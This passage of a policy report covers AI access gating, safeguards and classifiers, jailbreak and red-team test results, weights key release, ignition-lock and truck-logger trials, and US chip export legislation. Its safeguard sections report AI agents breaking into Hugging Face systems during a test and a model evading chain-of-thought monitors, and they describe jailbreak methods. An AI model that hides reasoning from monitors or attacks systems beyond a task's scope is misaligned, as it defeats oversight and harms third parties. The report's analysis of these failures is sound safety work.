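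Huang said in his written statement (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*) that Fleet Intelligence would "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that no company could stop it alone. The software could plausibly detect smuggling of enrolled chips, but it can't block anything, so it could prevent smuggling only through deterrence. An outside auditor could test the detection claim by choosing chips at random from Nvidia's sales records and asking the company to show where each one is. The sample would include chips that were never enrolled, which the figure of 100,000 leaves out.

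## Systems in use: restricted access to AI models

A company that hosts its own AI model can refuse a request and record who sent it. The model runs on servers that the company or its cloud partners control, so this gate needs no special chips and doesn't rely on customers to say honestly what they have installed.

The US developers OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their gates in 2026 because their newest models had become very good at breaking into computers. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating means Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

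### One request, from sign-up to review

Suppose a security consultant asks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to find security holes in a compiled program, which is machine code without the readable source code.

A user first needs an account, which Anthropic could refuse. Sign-up checks don't stop determined people, though. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes rivals using thousands of fake accounts to copy its models' abilities. Still, Anthropic can attach records to an account and close it later.

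Her account also determines which safeguards apply. Anthropic offers one model under two names. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. The consultant might write in her request that the program's owner has hired her, but the model can't check that, so vetting her account is safer than relying on the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of this kind somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model.

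The request then goes through two stages of screening. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. If an exchange looks related to cybersecurity, a separate language model then classifies it, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Anthropic allows people to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to be working without the source. The safeguards should therefore block the consultant, even though she is honest.

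On most of Anthropic's products she gets an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is like the RAND chip licence that slows a chip, instead of stopping it, when the licence expires. OpenAI's screening can also interrupt a reply partway through. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes a pause while a separate check determines whether the reply may continue. If a request passes the screening, the model may still refuse it, because both companies train their models to refuse harmful requests.

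Customers who are flagged repeatedly can lose their account. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity above a threshold can lead to a seven-day loss of access, which the customer can appeal. If a business gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and a review by staff. Otherwise, it may cut off the whole organisation.

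Finally, the company can tell the authorities. OpenAI's rules cover suspensions and appeals but don't specify when it would do this.

### Who gets the looser safeguards

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems. Members have to verify their identity, accept monitoring, keep to approved uses and make legal attestations, according to The Next Web. Since 1 September 2026, each individual account has also needed a hardware security key, a small login device that helps protect the account from theft.

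Daybreak has two tiers. The news report *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* describes Daybreak Blue as access to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, without its usual system-level cyber safeguards. OpenAI ties each Blue approval to a particular user or service, project, model and product, so a company can't transfer it. Daybreak Red needs separate approval and covers specialist cyber models. One of these, GPT-6 Cyber, also has a Critical rating, and before sending it requests, customers must register the internet addresses they will use.

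| Access | Who can use it | Cybersecurity work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | Paying ChatGPT customers and developers | Defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but not writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Fewer blocks, for tasks such as analysing malware |
| Daybreak Red | Defenders with separate approval | Specialist cyber models |
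| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anyone | Finding flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs, and not writing exploits |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted US organisations at launch | Looser limits, with wider access for defenders to follow |
| Claude Security | Anthropic's enterprise customers | Mythos 5.1 scans their code and suggests patches |

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the limits on standard Astra. At launch, even Daybreak Blue members had to wait for Astra's advanced cyber abilities, which OpenAI gave first to a small group of testers. Claude Security restricts access differently, by letting customers benefit from the stronger model on one task but not ask it for anything else.

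Access tiers greatly affect what a customer can get from a model. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that OpenAI's models completed between 1.5 and 95 percent of the same prompts, depending on the model variant and the account's access. Safety test results for a model therefore mean little unless they specify the account used.

Approved users still face some limits. OpenAI said that under its trusted-access scheme for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, safeguards would still block approved defenders from stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems.

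The companies that choose the members also profit from them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. Some US states have a similar problem with ignition locks, where the suppliers also filter the violation data.

### Wrongful blocks

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and wrongful blocks. At 5 percent, a service with a million sessions a day would interrupt 50,000 of them, far more than staff could read. Sending the affected customers to a weaker model is a practical compromise, since most have probably done nothing wrong.

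Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic promised users of its programming tool, Claude Code, about 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session. It also said that its biology safeguards now fired 85 percent less often on harmless medical and elementary biology questions.

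These are reductions from a starting rate that Anthropic hasn't published separately for cybersecurity or biology. Part of the 60 percent reduction comes from a change of policy rather than better accuracy, because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for flaws in source code.

Anthropic measured wrongful blocks more directly by sampling cyber-related sessions from two older models and having a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

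OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those on earlier models. This figure is even harder to interpret, because the safeguards might be catching ten times as many attackers or stopping many more honest security researchers, whose work can also look potentially harmful. For Astra, OpenAI warns that the checks may wrongly stop even work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity, especially long tasks that the AI carries out by itself.

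### Missed requests

Developers measure misses by sending requests that they know to be harmful. The results depend on which layers of protection are switched on.

| Test | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests to Fable 5.1 in seven languages | Harmful help in 0.47% of cases on Claude.ai and 5.33% through the API | No classifiers |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | Wrongly refused in 0.34% of cases on Claude.ai and none through the API | No classifiers |
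| Attempts to trick Astra into giving cyber help | 8.5% not refused, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own test set |
| 200 harmful or dual-use questions to Fable 5.1 | Useful information on two | Automated attacks by Gray Swan, a security company |

The API lets other companies' software use the model. The model handles harmful requests better on Claude.ai than through the API because Anthropic adds standing safety instructions there. Anthropic also graded replies strictly on purpose, and many of those it counted as harmful came from conversations about drugs in which the model discouraged use but gave too much practical detail.

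OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) using prompts that other AI models wrote specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models. The 91.5 percent refusal rate probably comes from these tests, which would bias the comparison with Sol in Astra's favor. OpenAI ran the tests without its production classifiers, so they measure only the refusals it trained into the model.

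Even a high refusal rate gives limited protection against somebody who can keep trying. If Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts and the attempts were independent, it would have about a 17 percent chance (0.915^20) of refusing 20 in a row. Real attempts aren't independent, and ordinary requests are easier to judge than these. Still, because repeated attempts can succeed, the companies also need classifiers and a record that lets them suspend an account after the third or fourth suspicious request.

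Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers flag essentially everything in its main test of harmful cyber requests. The test can therefore no longer reveal weaknesses, so attacks by outsiders are more informative. Trajectory Labs, a testing company under contract, sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to reproduce known exploits. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it did get one, but a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps, and Fable 5.1 answered only requests that Anthropic's policy allows. No single gatekeeper sees the whole job in such cases, and cloud companies have the same difficulty when a training run is split among several providers.

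Gray Swan's automated attacker got nothing useful on the 100 clearly harmful questions, but with so few questions the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

### Who keeps the logs

Both developers offer "zero data retention" to business customers, such as banks and hospitals, that don't want an AI company to store their conversations. This leaves less of a record for staff to review, so OpenAI adds blocks on individual requests for these customers.

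Anthropic plans to let eligible businesses keep the data in their own cloud storage, under a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It developed the system with more than 100 customers and said in September 2026 that it would become available in phases, starting later that autumn. Automated checks would still look for misuse, but by default the customer would do any human review. This could work well for a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee, but it would be much less useful if the customer is a front for criminals, because the reviewers would be working for the criminals. When the logs are on the developer's own servers, a government may be able to demand them, within limits set by the courts.

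The danger also may not come from the customer. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Identity checks on customers couldn't have prevented that. OpenAI has since added automatic monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, both inside the company and for customers. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review it before it continues, while a task running through the API stops.

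The monitoring depends partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A log of the model's actions doesn't have this weakness, but it may reveal a problem later than the chain of thought would.

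### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, although some of the passwords it reported didn't work and some of the information it labelled secret was already public.

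Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the operation and closed accounts as it identified them. It notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published a report in November, about two months after detecting the operation, and said it had improved its classifiers and its methods for finding similar activity.

The gate failed here, because the group had working accounts and the model carried out its requests. Monitoring exposed the campaign only after the group had broken into some organisations, but those organisations could then respond, and the group lost its access to Claude before it could attack others.

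Anthropic gave the date it noticed the campaign but not the date of the first malicious request, so outsiders can't work out how long detection took. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI promises a round-the-clock team to investigate newly found jailbreaks, but it doesn't say how quickly it usually detects misuse either. Detection speed matters for a gate with remote reporting because an attack that takes an hour will be over before a weekly review.

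### Weights on a customer's machine

Some customers want to run a model in their own building. The developer then loses control of the server, but it can still control the key to the weights:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the customer the encrypted file.
2. The customer's machine starts approved software inside a trusted execution environment. The software generates a new key pair.
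3. The developer's key server sends a random number. The machine returns an attestation covering that number, the software's hash and the new public key.
4. The server checks the attestation. If the hardware and software are on its approved list, it encrypts the key to the weights with the machine's public key and sends it back.
5. The software decrypts the weights inside the trusted execution environment.

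Including the public key in the attestation prevents the owner from using an approved machine's attestation to have the decryption key sent to an unprotected machine.

Microsoft already sells the key-server part of this on its Azure cloud as Secure Key Release. The developer gets a small report whenever a machine restarts, because the machine must request the key again. The developer can also build its request classifiers into the approved software. If the customer removes them, the software's hash changes and the server withholds the key. Logs of individual requests remain on the customer's machine unless the software sends them out.

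A developer can cut off a customer by refusing the next key request, but a machine that is already running will continue until it restarts. Requiring the software to renew its permission regularly would close this gap, but would bring the same risk of outages as a chip licence. The larger weakness is physical access, which researchers have already used to defeat attestation. A forged attestation would cause the server to send the key to a machine that doesn't protect it. Key release is therefore reasonable for a hospital that could lose its contract, but risky for a customer with the skill and motive to attack its own machine.

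### Published weights

These controls stop working once a developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download the file and run it without getting a key from a server, so the developer can't refuse requests or receive reports of use. Users can leave out any classifier published with the model, and they can retrain the model to remove its refusals. A licence may forbid this, but to enforce it the developer would have to find the user and sue.

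Encrypting a later version doesn't help either, because the earlier copies still work. Only the controls on chips and rented compute remain, and they do little to prevent small-scale use.

Keeping the weights private doesn't fully protect a model's abilities from being copied. In distillation, someone trains another model on a large number of the original model's answers, and the new model may have no safeguards. Anthropic has made Fable 5.1 harder to distill, partly by restricting what new API accounts can do. Its gate therefore has to detect customers who are copying the model as well as those who are misusing it.

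### What the companies' own reports can support

Anyone with an ordinary account can check some of these claims, such as whether Fable 5.1 hands a forbidden cyber request to an older model or whether OpenAI returns an error. The reports are fairly good evidence of how two models from the same company compare when the company ran the same test on both. They can't be used to rank OpenAI against Anthropic, because each company chose its own prompts and its own definition of a harmful answer.

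Some of the companies' findings go against their own interests, which makes them more believable. Anthropic reported that without its extra safeguards, Fable 5.1 handled single harmful requests slightly worse than recent Claude models had. OpenAI disclosed that Astra had become harder to monitor. By contrast, OpenAI believes its customer safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but it bases this on tests it ran itself after the event, and it had a strong interest in that result.

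The share of misuse that goes undetected in real use is the hardest figure to establish. A company can count the misuse it finds, but not the misuse that gets past both its classifiers and its reviewers. A rise in account closures could therefore mean more attackers or better detection.

An outside tester could better measure how well a company blocks and detects misuse by opening ordinary accounts, sending harmful requests without warning the monitoring staff, and recording how many got through and how long each account stayed open. Staff would need a way to tell the tests from real attacks before calling the authorities. The testers in Anthropic's report worked under contract and focused on whether they could get a harmful answer. They didn't publish how long it would have taken anyone to notice them.

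## Trials of ignition locks and truck loggers

Road-safety researchers can't count every offence either, because police catch very few drunk drivers. They have partly solved this by randomly giving some offenders an ignition lock and others the usual supervision, then comparing new offences in the two groups. The evidence on AI chips comes from designs, laboratory tests and company statements, which can't show how people behave over several years when a device blocks or reports them.

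### A year with the lock

*Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (Beck, Rauch and colleagues, 1999) reports the first randomised trial of ignition locks, run in Maryland. The 1,387 drivers had lost their licences after at least two alcohol offences in five years or three in ten years. All had applied to drive again, and a board of doctors had judged them recovered enough to do so.

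For one year, 698 of them could drive only cars with an ignition lock. The other 689 got the usual conditions, which banned driving after drinking any alcohol and in most cases required regular meetings with a probation monitor. The trial therefore compared the lock with human supervision rather than with no supervision.

During that year, 17 drivers in the lock group (2.4 percent) were caught committing another alcohol offence, compared with 46 in the control group (6.7 percent). That is a reduction of 64 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 79 percent), or one fewer known reoffender for every 24 drivers in the programme. The true number of offences was much higher, since Beck and colleagues cite estimates that a driver makes at least 200 drunk trips for each arrest. But the police should have missed about the same share in both groups, so the percentage reduction is more reliable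 than the totals.

The benefit disappeared in the second year, when the restriction ended and most drivers had their locks removed. Among drivers who had not yet reoffended, 3.5 percent of the lock group and 2.6 percent of the control group did so that year, a difference small enough to be chance. The comparison is also slightly biased against the lock group. The count excluded the 46 control drivers and 17 lock drivers who had already reoffended, so more of the people likely to reoffend remained in the lock group.

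The lock can't explain the whole effect, because only 57 percent of the lock group installed one and used it throughout. Another 23 percent had no car and signed a promise not to drive without a lock, and 7 percent did each for part of the year. The other 14 percent never complied and stayed suspended. Beck and colleagues counted all of these drivers in the lock group's results, so the programme didn't look better just because the most cooperative drivers had installed locks.

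Ten of the 17 reoffenders had installed a lock, and two had signed the promise. People without cars drive less anyway, but the restriction on the licence and the threat of suspension probably also helped prevent reoffending. The ten with locks could have cheated them, which was easier with older models, or driven another car.

### When nobody acts on the records

*Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions on drivers* (Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues, 2010) repeated the Maryland trial with more drivers and a two-year restriction, and the results were quite different.

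| | Beck and colleagues | Rauch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 1,387 | 1,927 |
| Length of restriction | 1 year | 2 years |
| Reoffending during the restriction | 64% lower | 36% lower |
| Reoffending afterwards | 33% higher over 1 year, but not statistically significant | 26% lower over 2 years |
| Reoffending over the whole study | 36% lower | 32% lower |
| Never complied | 14% of the lock group | 22% of the lock group |
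| Supervision of the lock group | Close, with strict penalties | Almost none |

By the time of the later trial, the licensing agency had replaced all the lock programme's staff and had practically stopped enforcing the rules. Drivers who disconnected the lock, refused breath tests on the road or repeatedly tested above the legal limit faced no penalty. At the end of the two years, the agency congratulated them by letter on completing the programme.

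Rauch and colleagues believe this is the main reason the lock reduced reoffending by only 36 percent while the restriction applied. If they are right, the programme lost nearly half its effect when the agency stopped acting on the records. But the trials took place several years apart, and other things changed too, including Maryland's legal limit, which dropped from 0.10 to 0.08 in October 2001. The confidence intervals also overlap, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

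A third Maryland trial, reported in *The Effects of Closer Monitoring on Driver Compliance with Interlock Restrictions* (Zador, Ahlin and colleagues, 2011), tested supervision directly. It randomly assigned 2,168 repeat offenders in the lock programme to either the agency's standard monitoring or closer monitoring by Westat, a research company.

The researchers counted violations per 1,000 engine starts, including failed tests, refused retests and disconnections. All the rates were lower under closer monitoring. The differences were statistically significant for failed tests at startup and for two combined measures. Compliance improved over time in both groups, which suggests that drivers learned how to avoid violations.

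These violations all came from the lock's records. A driver under closer monitoring might drink less before driving, or he might take a car without a lock, and his record would improve either way. A chip owner could improve his record the same way, by moving forbidden work to chips without a meter. Zador and colleagues give good evidence that closer monitoring makes people comply with a device, but arrests would be a better test of whether it makes them drive drunk less often.

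The records can also help identify drivers who need treatment. Florida counted two blocked starts within four hours as a violation and required treatment for alcohol problems after a driver's third violation. *Mandating Treatment Based on Interlock Performance* compared 640 repeat offenders who received this treatment with 806 similar drivers who were not required to get it. After the locks came off, the treated drivers reoffended 32 percent less, with a confidence interval of 9 to 49 percent. The study matched the drivers instead of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

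### After the lock comes off

The two Maryland trials that measured reoffending differ on whether the lock has a lasting effect. Rauch and colleagues suggest that two years of failed starts may have taught drivers not to drink before driving, whereas one year was too short. However, their result is barely statistically significant. The earlier trial had so few reoffenders in its second year that its confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 28 percent to more than a doubling, which only just includes the 26 percent reduction found in the later trial.

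Most other research found that the effect ends when the lock is removed. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*, a 2014 review, cites two analyses of combined studies that put the reduction at about 64 percent while the lock is on the car. All but one of the evaluations it covers found no benefit after removal. GAO reached the same conclusion in 2014.

This matters less for chips, because a licence check built into a chip could stay there for the chip's whole working life. The nearest equivalent to removing an ignition lock is the owner buying new chips without a licence check, if he can get them.

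Getting people to accept an ignition lock is a bigger problem. GAO reports an estimate that only 15 to 20 percent of people arrested for drunk driving install one, partly because some states lack the staff to check. Many offenders prefer a short license suspension, though more accept a lock when the alternative is house arrest with electronic monitoring. Chip buyers would also compare a locked chip with the alternatives available to them.

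Penalties can backfire by removing people from the programme that monitors them. Maryland's Motor Vehicle Administration says its locks stopped nearly 3,100 attempts to start or drive a car above the legal alcohol limit in fiscal year 2025. Under its previous rules, a driver who tried to start the car after drinking in more than three separate months was removed from the programme and faced losing his licence. Many suspended drivers keep driving, and he would no longer have a lock or a log. The agency has since changed the rules, partly to help people continue driving legally. A regulator that punished a company by cancelling its chip licences could similarly push it towards chips that nobody monitors.

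Evidence on ignition locks is weaker for crashes than for arrests. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, a 2022 overview, found that the locks did not reduce alcohol-related crashes, but it relied on a single review whose search for studies ended in 2007. *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 review, cites newer research covering 2001 to 2019, which found that states requiring locks for everyone convicted of drunk driving had 26 percent fewer drivers above the legal limit in fatal crashes than states with no such law. Part of that difference may be due to heavier policing of drunk driving in states with strict lock laws.

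### Truck loggers: better records, no fewer crashes

In December 2017, the US government began requiring nearly all heavy trucks to carry an electronic logger, which reports a driver's hours but doesn't block driving beyond the legal limit. Drivers had previously kept paper logs, which were easier to falsify. The Department of Transportation expected the loggers to reduce fatigue and so prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

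Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested this using four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Their control group was eight large trucking companies that had installed loggers years earlier. The new rule shouldn't have changed much for those companies, so comparing against them helps separate its effects from other changes on the roads.

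As intended, the loggers reduced violations of the limits on driving hours, which fell by 43 percent at companies with one truck, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. But violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26 percent at the same companies. Crashes among small companies did not fall and may have increased. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reports increases of 11.6 percent for independent owner-operators and 9 percent for companies with two to 20 trucks.

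Once drivers could no longer hide extra hours, many apparently drove faster during the hours they had, probably because they earn more by covering more miles. Criminologists call this offence displacement, where people stop breaking a monitored rule and break another one instead. Here the new offence may be worse, since research links fatal crashes more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

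This was not a randomised trial, and a company with one truck differs from a very large one in many ways. If freight demand rose in 2018, for instance, that might have affected small companies more. The data also end less than nine months after the rule began. According to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*, enforcement began only five months before the data end. Drivers may have adjusted later, though FreightWaves reports that the government could not confirm any improvement in safety.

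Adding a gate would probably not have solved the problem. A truck that stopped when its driver ran out of hours would have enforced the limit better, but it would also have given him even more reason to speed beforehand. The same could happen with a limit on total FLOP. Safety testing also uses compute, so a company close to its limit might cut its testing to leave more for training. Nobody has tested whether companies would do this, but a regulator could check by tracking safety testing as well as total FLOP.

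### Drivers and smugglers

The Maryland drivers were unusually easy to supervise. The state knew their names and records, and it controlled the licenses they were applying for. People who preferred to drive illegally never entered the trials. Even so, between a seventh and about a fifth of each lock group failed to comply. A chip smuggler is harder to supervise because he can register a new shell company when he loses one, and the government he supplies may protect him.

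Smugglers can also have far more technical skill than drunk drivers. A driver might hot-wire his car but is unlikely to analyze the lock in a laboratory. A government could analyze an AI chip that way, and some of the flaws it found might be exploitable on every chip of that model. Drivers in the closer-monitoring trial became more compliant with practice, but a smuggling network might instead get better at evasion.

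Harm also adds up differently for chips than for drunk driving. Each drunk trip that a lock prevents makes the roads safer, so a 64 percent reduction is a great success. If a chip gate cut the number of chips smuggled to China by the same 64 percent, from 100,000 to 36,000, the remaining chips could still complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 80 days at the speed assumed in the 30-day licence example. All 100,000 would have needed about 29 days. The gate would delay that run by less than two months, though it would also leave much less compute for everything else.

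The comparison works better for companies that want to stay in business. A neocloud that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips has a good reason to cooperate, like a driver who wants his licence back. Small trucking companies are an even closer match, because they are businesses that break rules under commercial pressure. The vehicle studies suggest that such companies would comply more often if someone followed up on their reports, and that some would break rules the reports didn't cover. The effectiveness of Nvidia's requirement that neoclouds install Fleet Intelligence could therefore depend heavily on penalties that Nvidia hasn't yet described.

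A regulator could test whether closer monitoring reduces chip diversion by randomly assigning neoclouds to closer or standard monitoring, then counting their chips in surprise inspections. The inspections would measure diversion independently of the monitoring software. But even with 1,000 companies split evenly, five of which would otherwise divert chips, halving the diversion rate in one group would lower its expected number of diverters from 2.5 to 1.25, a difference no statistical test could reliably detect. The trial could show whether closer monitoring reduced gaps in reporting, but it would need far more companies to show whether closer monitoring reduced diversion.

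## Statutes and rules that require gates or reports

Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a neocloud that ignores its monitoring requirement, but fining the neocloud or prosecuting its managers requires a law. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the department when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have stopped the training.

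The rule was still unfinished in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind it. The training reports lost their legal basis, but the identity checks had a separate one in an order Trump had signed in January 2021. Since the revocation, Congress and the department have concentrated on chips outside the United States.

### Three versions of the Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and six others. The original text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip sent abroad.

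The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The blogger Laiba Rehman compares the 2025 and March 2026 versions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) and mainly criticises the longer deadlines.

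| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What satisfies the requirement | Location verification | On-site audits, pings or another option that Commerce accepts | On-site audits, company declarations, pings or another method that Commerce finds reliable |
| Reports to BIS | Exporters must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce must require a report when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce may require the same report |
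| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require any that it judges appropriate, within about three years | Commerce may require them, within about four years | Same as March |

What the bill calls "attestations" are declarations by a person at the company, not by a chip. Only a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce trusts can use this option. A US company has to certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips.

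Audits and pings give very different protection. The bill requires "periodic" audits without saying how often. If inspectors came once a year, the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case could run in China for six months on average before the next visit. At the speed assumed for the 30-day licence, they could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Rehman also wants the audits to be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can move the evidence.

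Under the May 2025 version, an exporter would have had to report only after it obtained credible information, so one that never looked for its chips would have had little to report. The March version would require the company to tell BIS if a chip stops responding and nobody can show that it is still in place, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. BIS could then investigate. The June text changed "includes a reporting requirement" to "may include", so Commerce could set up the whole system without requiring companies to send it reports.

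The June version also covers fewer products. The 2025 bill applied to everything in the export categories for advanced chips and the computers that contain them. In June, Huizenga limited the bill to products designed or marketed for data centres, and left out ordinary processors and network switches. The June version does not apply to chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive any of the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, but it would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

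Both the 2025 and June versions would let BIS keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. Rehman objects that the record is optional. Her objection is reasonable because BIS would need the record to notice chips that never report.

Confidentiality gets less attention. The 2025 version required Commerce to prioritise it only when requiring the stronger mechanisms. The June version adds cybersecurity to that instruction and calls for rules on how companies share information securely, including in countries with strict data laws. It also applies the confidentiality provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which generally keeps export-licence records from the public. Neither version limits how long BIS may keep a chip's location history.

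### Kill switches and geofencing

The May 2025 bill allowed for a kill switch without requiring one. It would have ordered Commerce to study ways to verify a chip's workload and to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If Commerce had judged such a method appropriate, it would have had to require it on exported chips, so a reporting law could have become a gate without another vote in Congress.

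The June version drops both items from the study. It adds that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a chip work only in permitted places. A similar clause covers location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware.

The kill-switch clause prevents the Act from being read as an order to install kill switches. It doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring them under some other power, and the same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law. CAIS Action Fund therefore overstates the clause when it calls it an explicit ban. Nvidia's customers may care about the difference, since they fear a future administration with different plans.

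As written in June, the bill would add a condition to the existing gate at the border by barring exporters from shipping a chip without an approved mechanism. It would not create a gate on the chip's operation. Once abroad, the chip would keep running wherever it went, and the government would rely on reports, audits and penalties.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which analyses the March version, estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year, for a total of $12 million by 2031. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. If daily checks on 100,000 lawful chips raised 36,500 false alarms a year, as in the earlier illustration, each employee would also have 3,650 alarms to handle. The plan is workable only if companies resolve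 nearly all of the alarms themselves, and companies have an interest in finding innocent explanations.

The budget office also notes that anyone involved in producing, selling or transferring the chips would have to give the department information on request, even if they don't need an export licence. It expects this to cost firms little because they already have the information.

### The defence bill

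Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for half a century, so legislators try to attach other bills to it. By November 2026 the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act and two related measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the other, the Match Act, would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

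Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, had approved them the day before. Her sources said the measures had changed little and expected the full package within days. As of 4 December, Congress had not published the final text or passed the package. Eastland described the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which fits the looser 2026 versions better than the original but doesn't establish whether reports to BIS will be compulsory.

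If the president signs the bill in December 2026 with the one-year deadline intact, the first mechanisms will be due by December 2027. Chips already outside the country would need the mechanisms only if somebody re-exported or transferred them.

### The remote-access rule

Tracking a chip doesn't reveal whether a Chinese company is renting it over the internet. BIS released a rule addressing this problem on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later as an interim final rule, so companies must follow it while BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

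The rule measures rented compute by total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operand. Under the main test, as described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs an export licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to or for a company based in a restricted country. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

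Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 1,000 H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen. That is about 16 million TPP, so the rule applies:

1. Before shipping more chips, the supplier must ask the data centre about its customers and who owns them, and keep records of the answers.
2. If the data centre won't or can't answer, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so the supplier can't protect itself by not asking.
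3. Once the supplier knows about the Shenzhen parent, it needs a licence to ship.
4. The data centre also needs a licence to go on serving the subsidiary with the chips it already has. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) puts the deadline for existing services at 90 days after the rule took effect, which is 17 February 2027.

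The fourth step is unusual because it extends an export control to chips that have already crossed the border. If a data centre starts serving a restricted customer two years after buying its chips, it needs permission at that point. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn their buyers of this requirement. BIS has limited power over a foreign operator, but it can threaten to cut off the operator's future supply.

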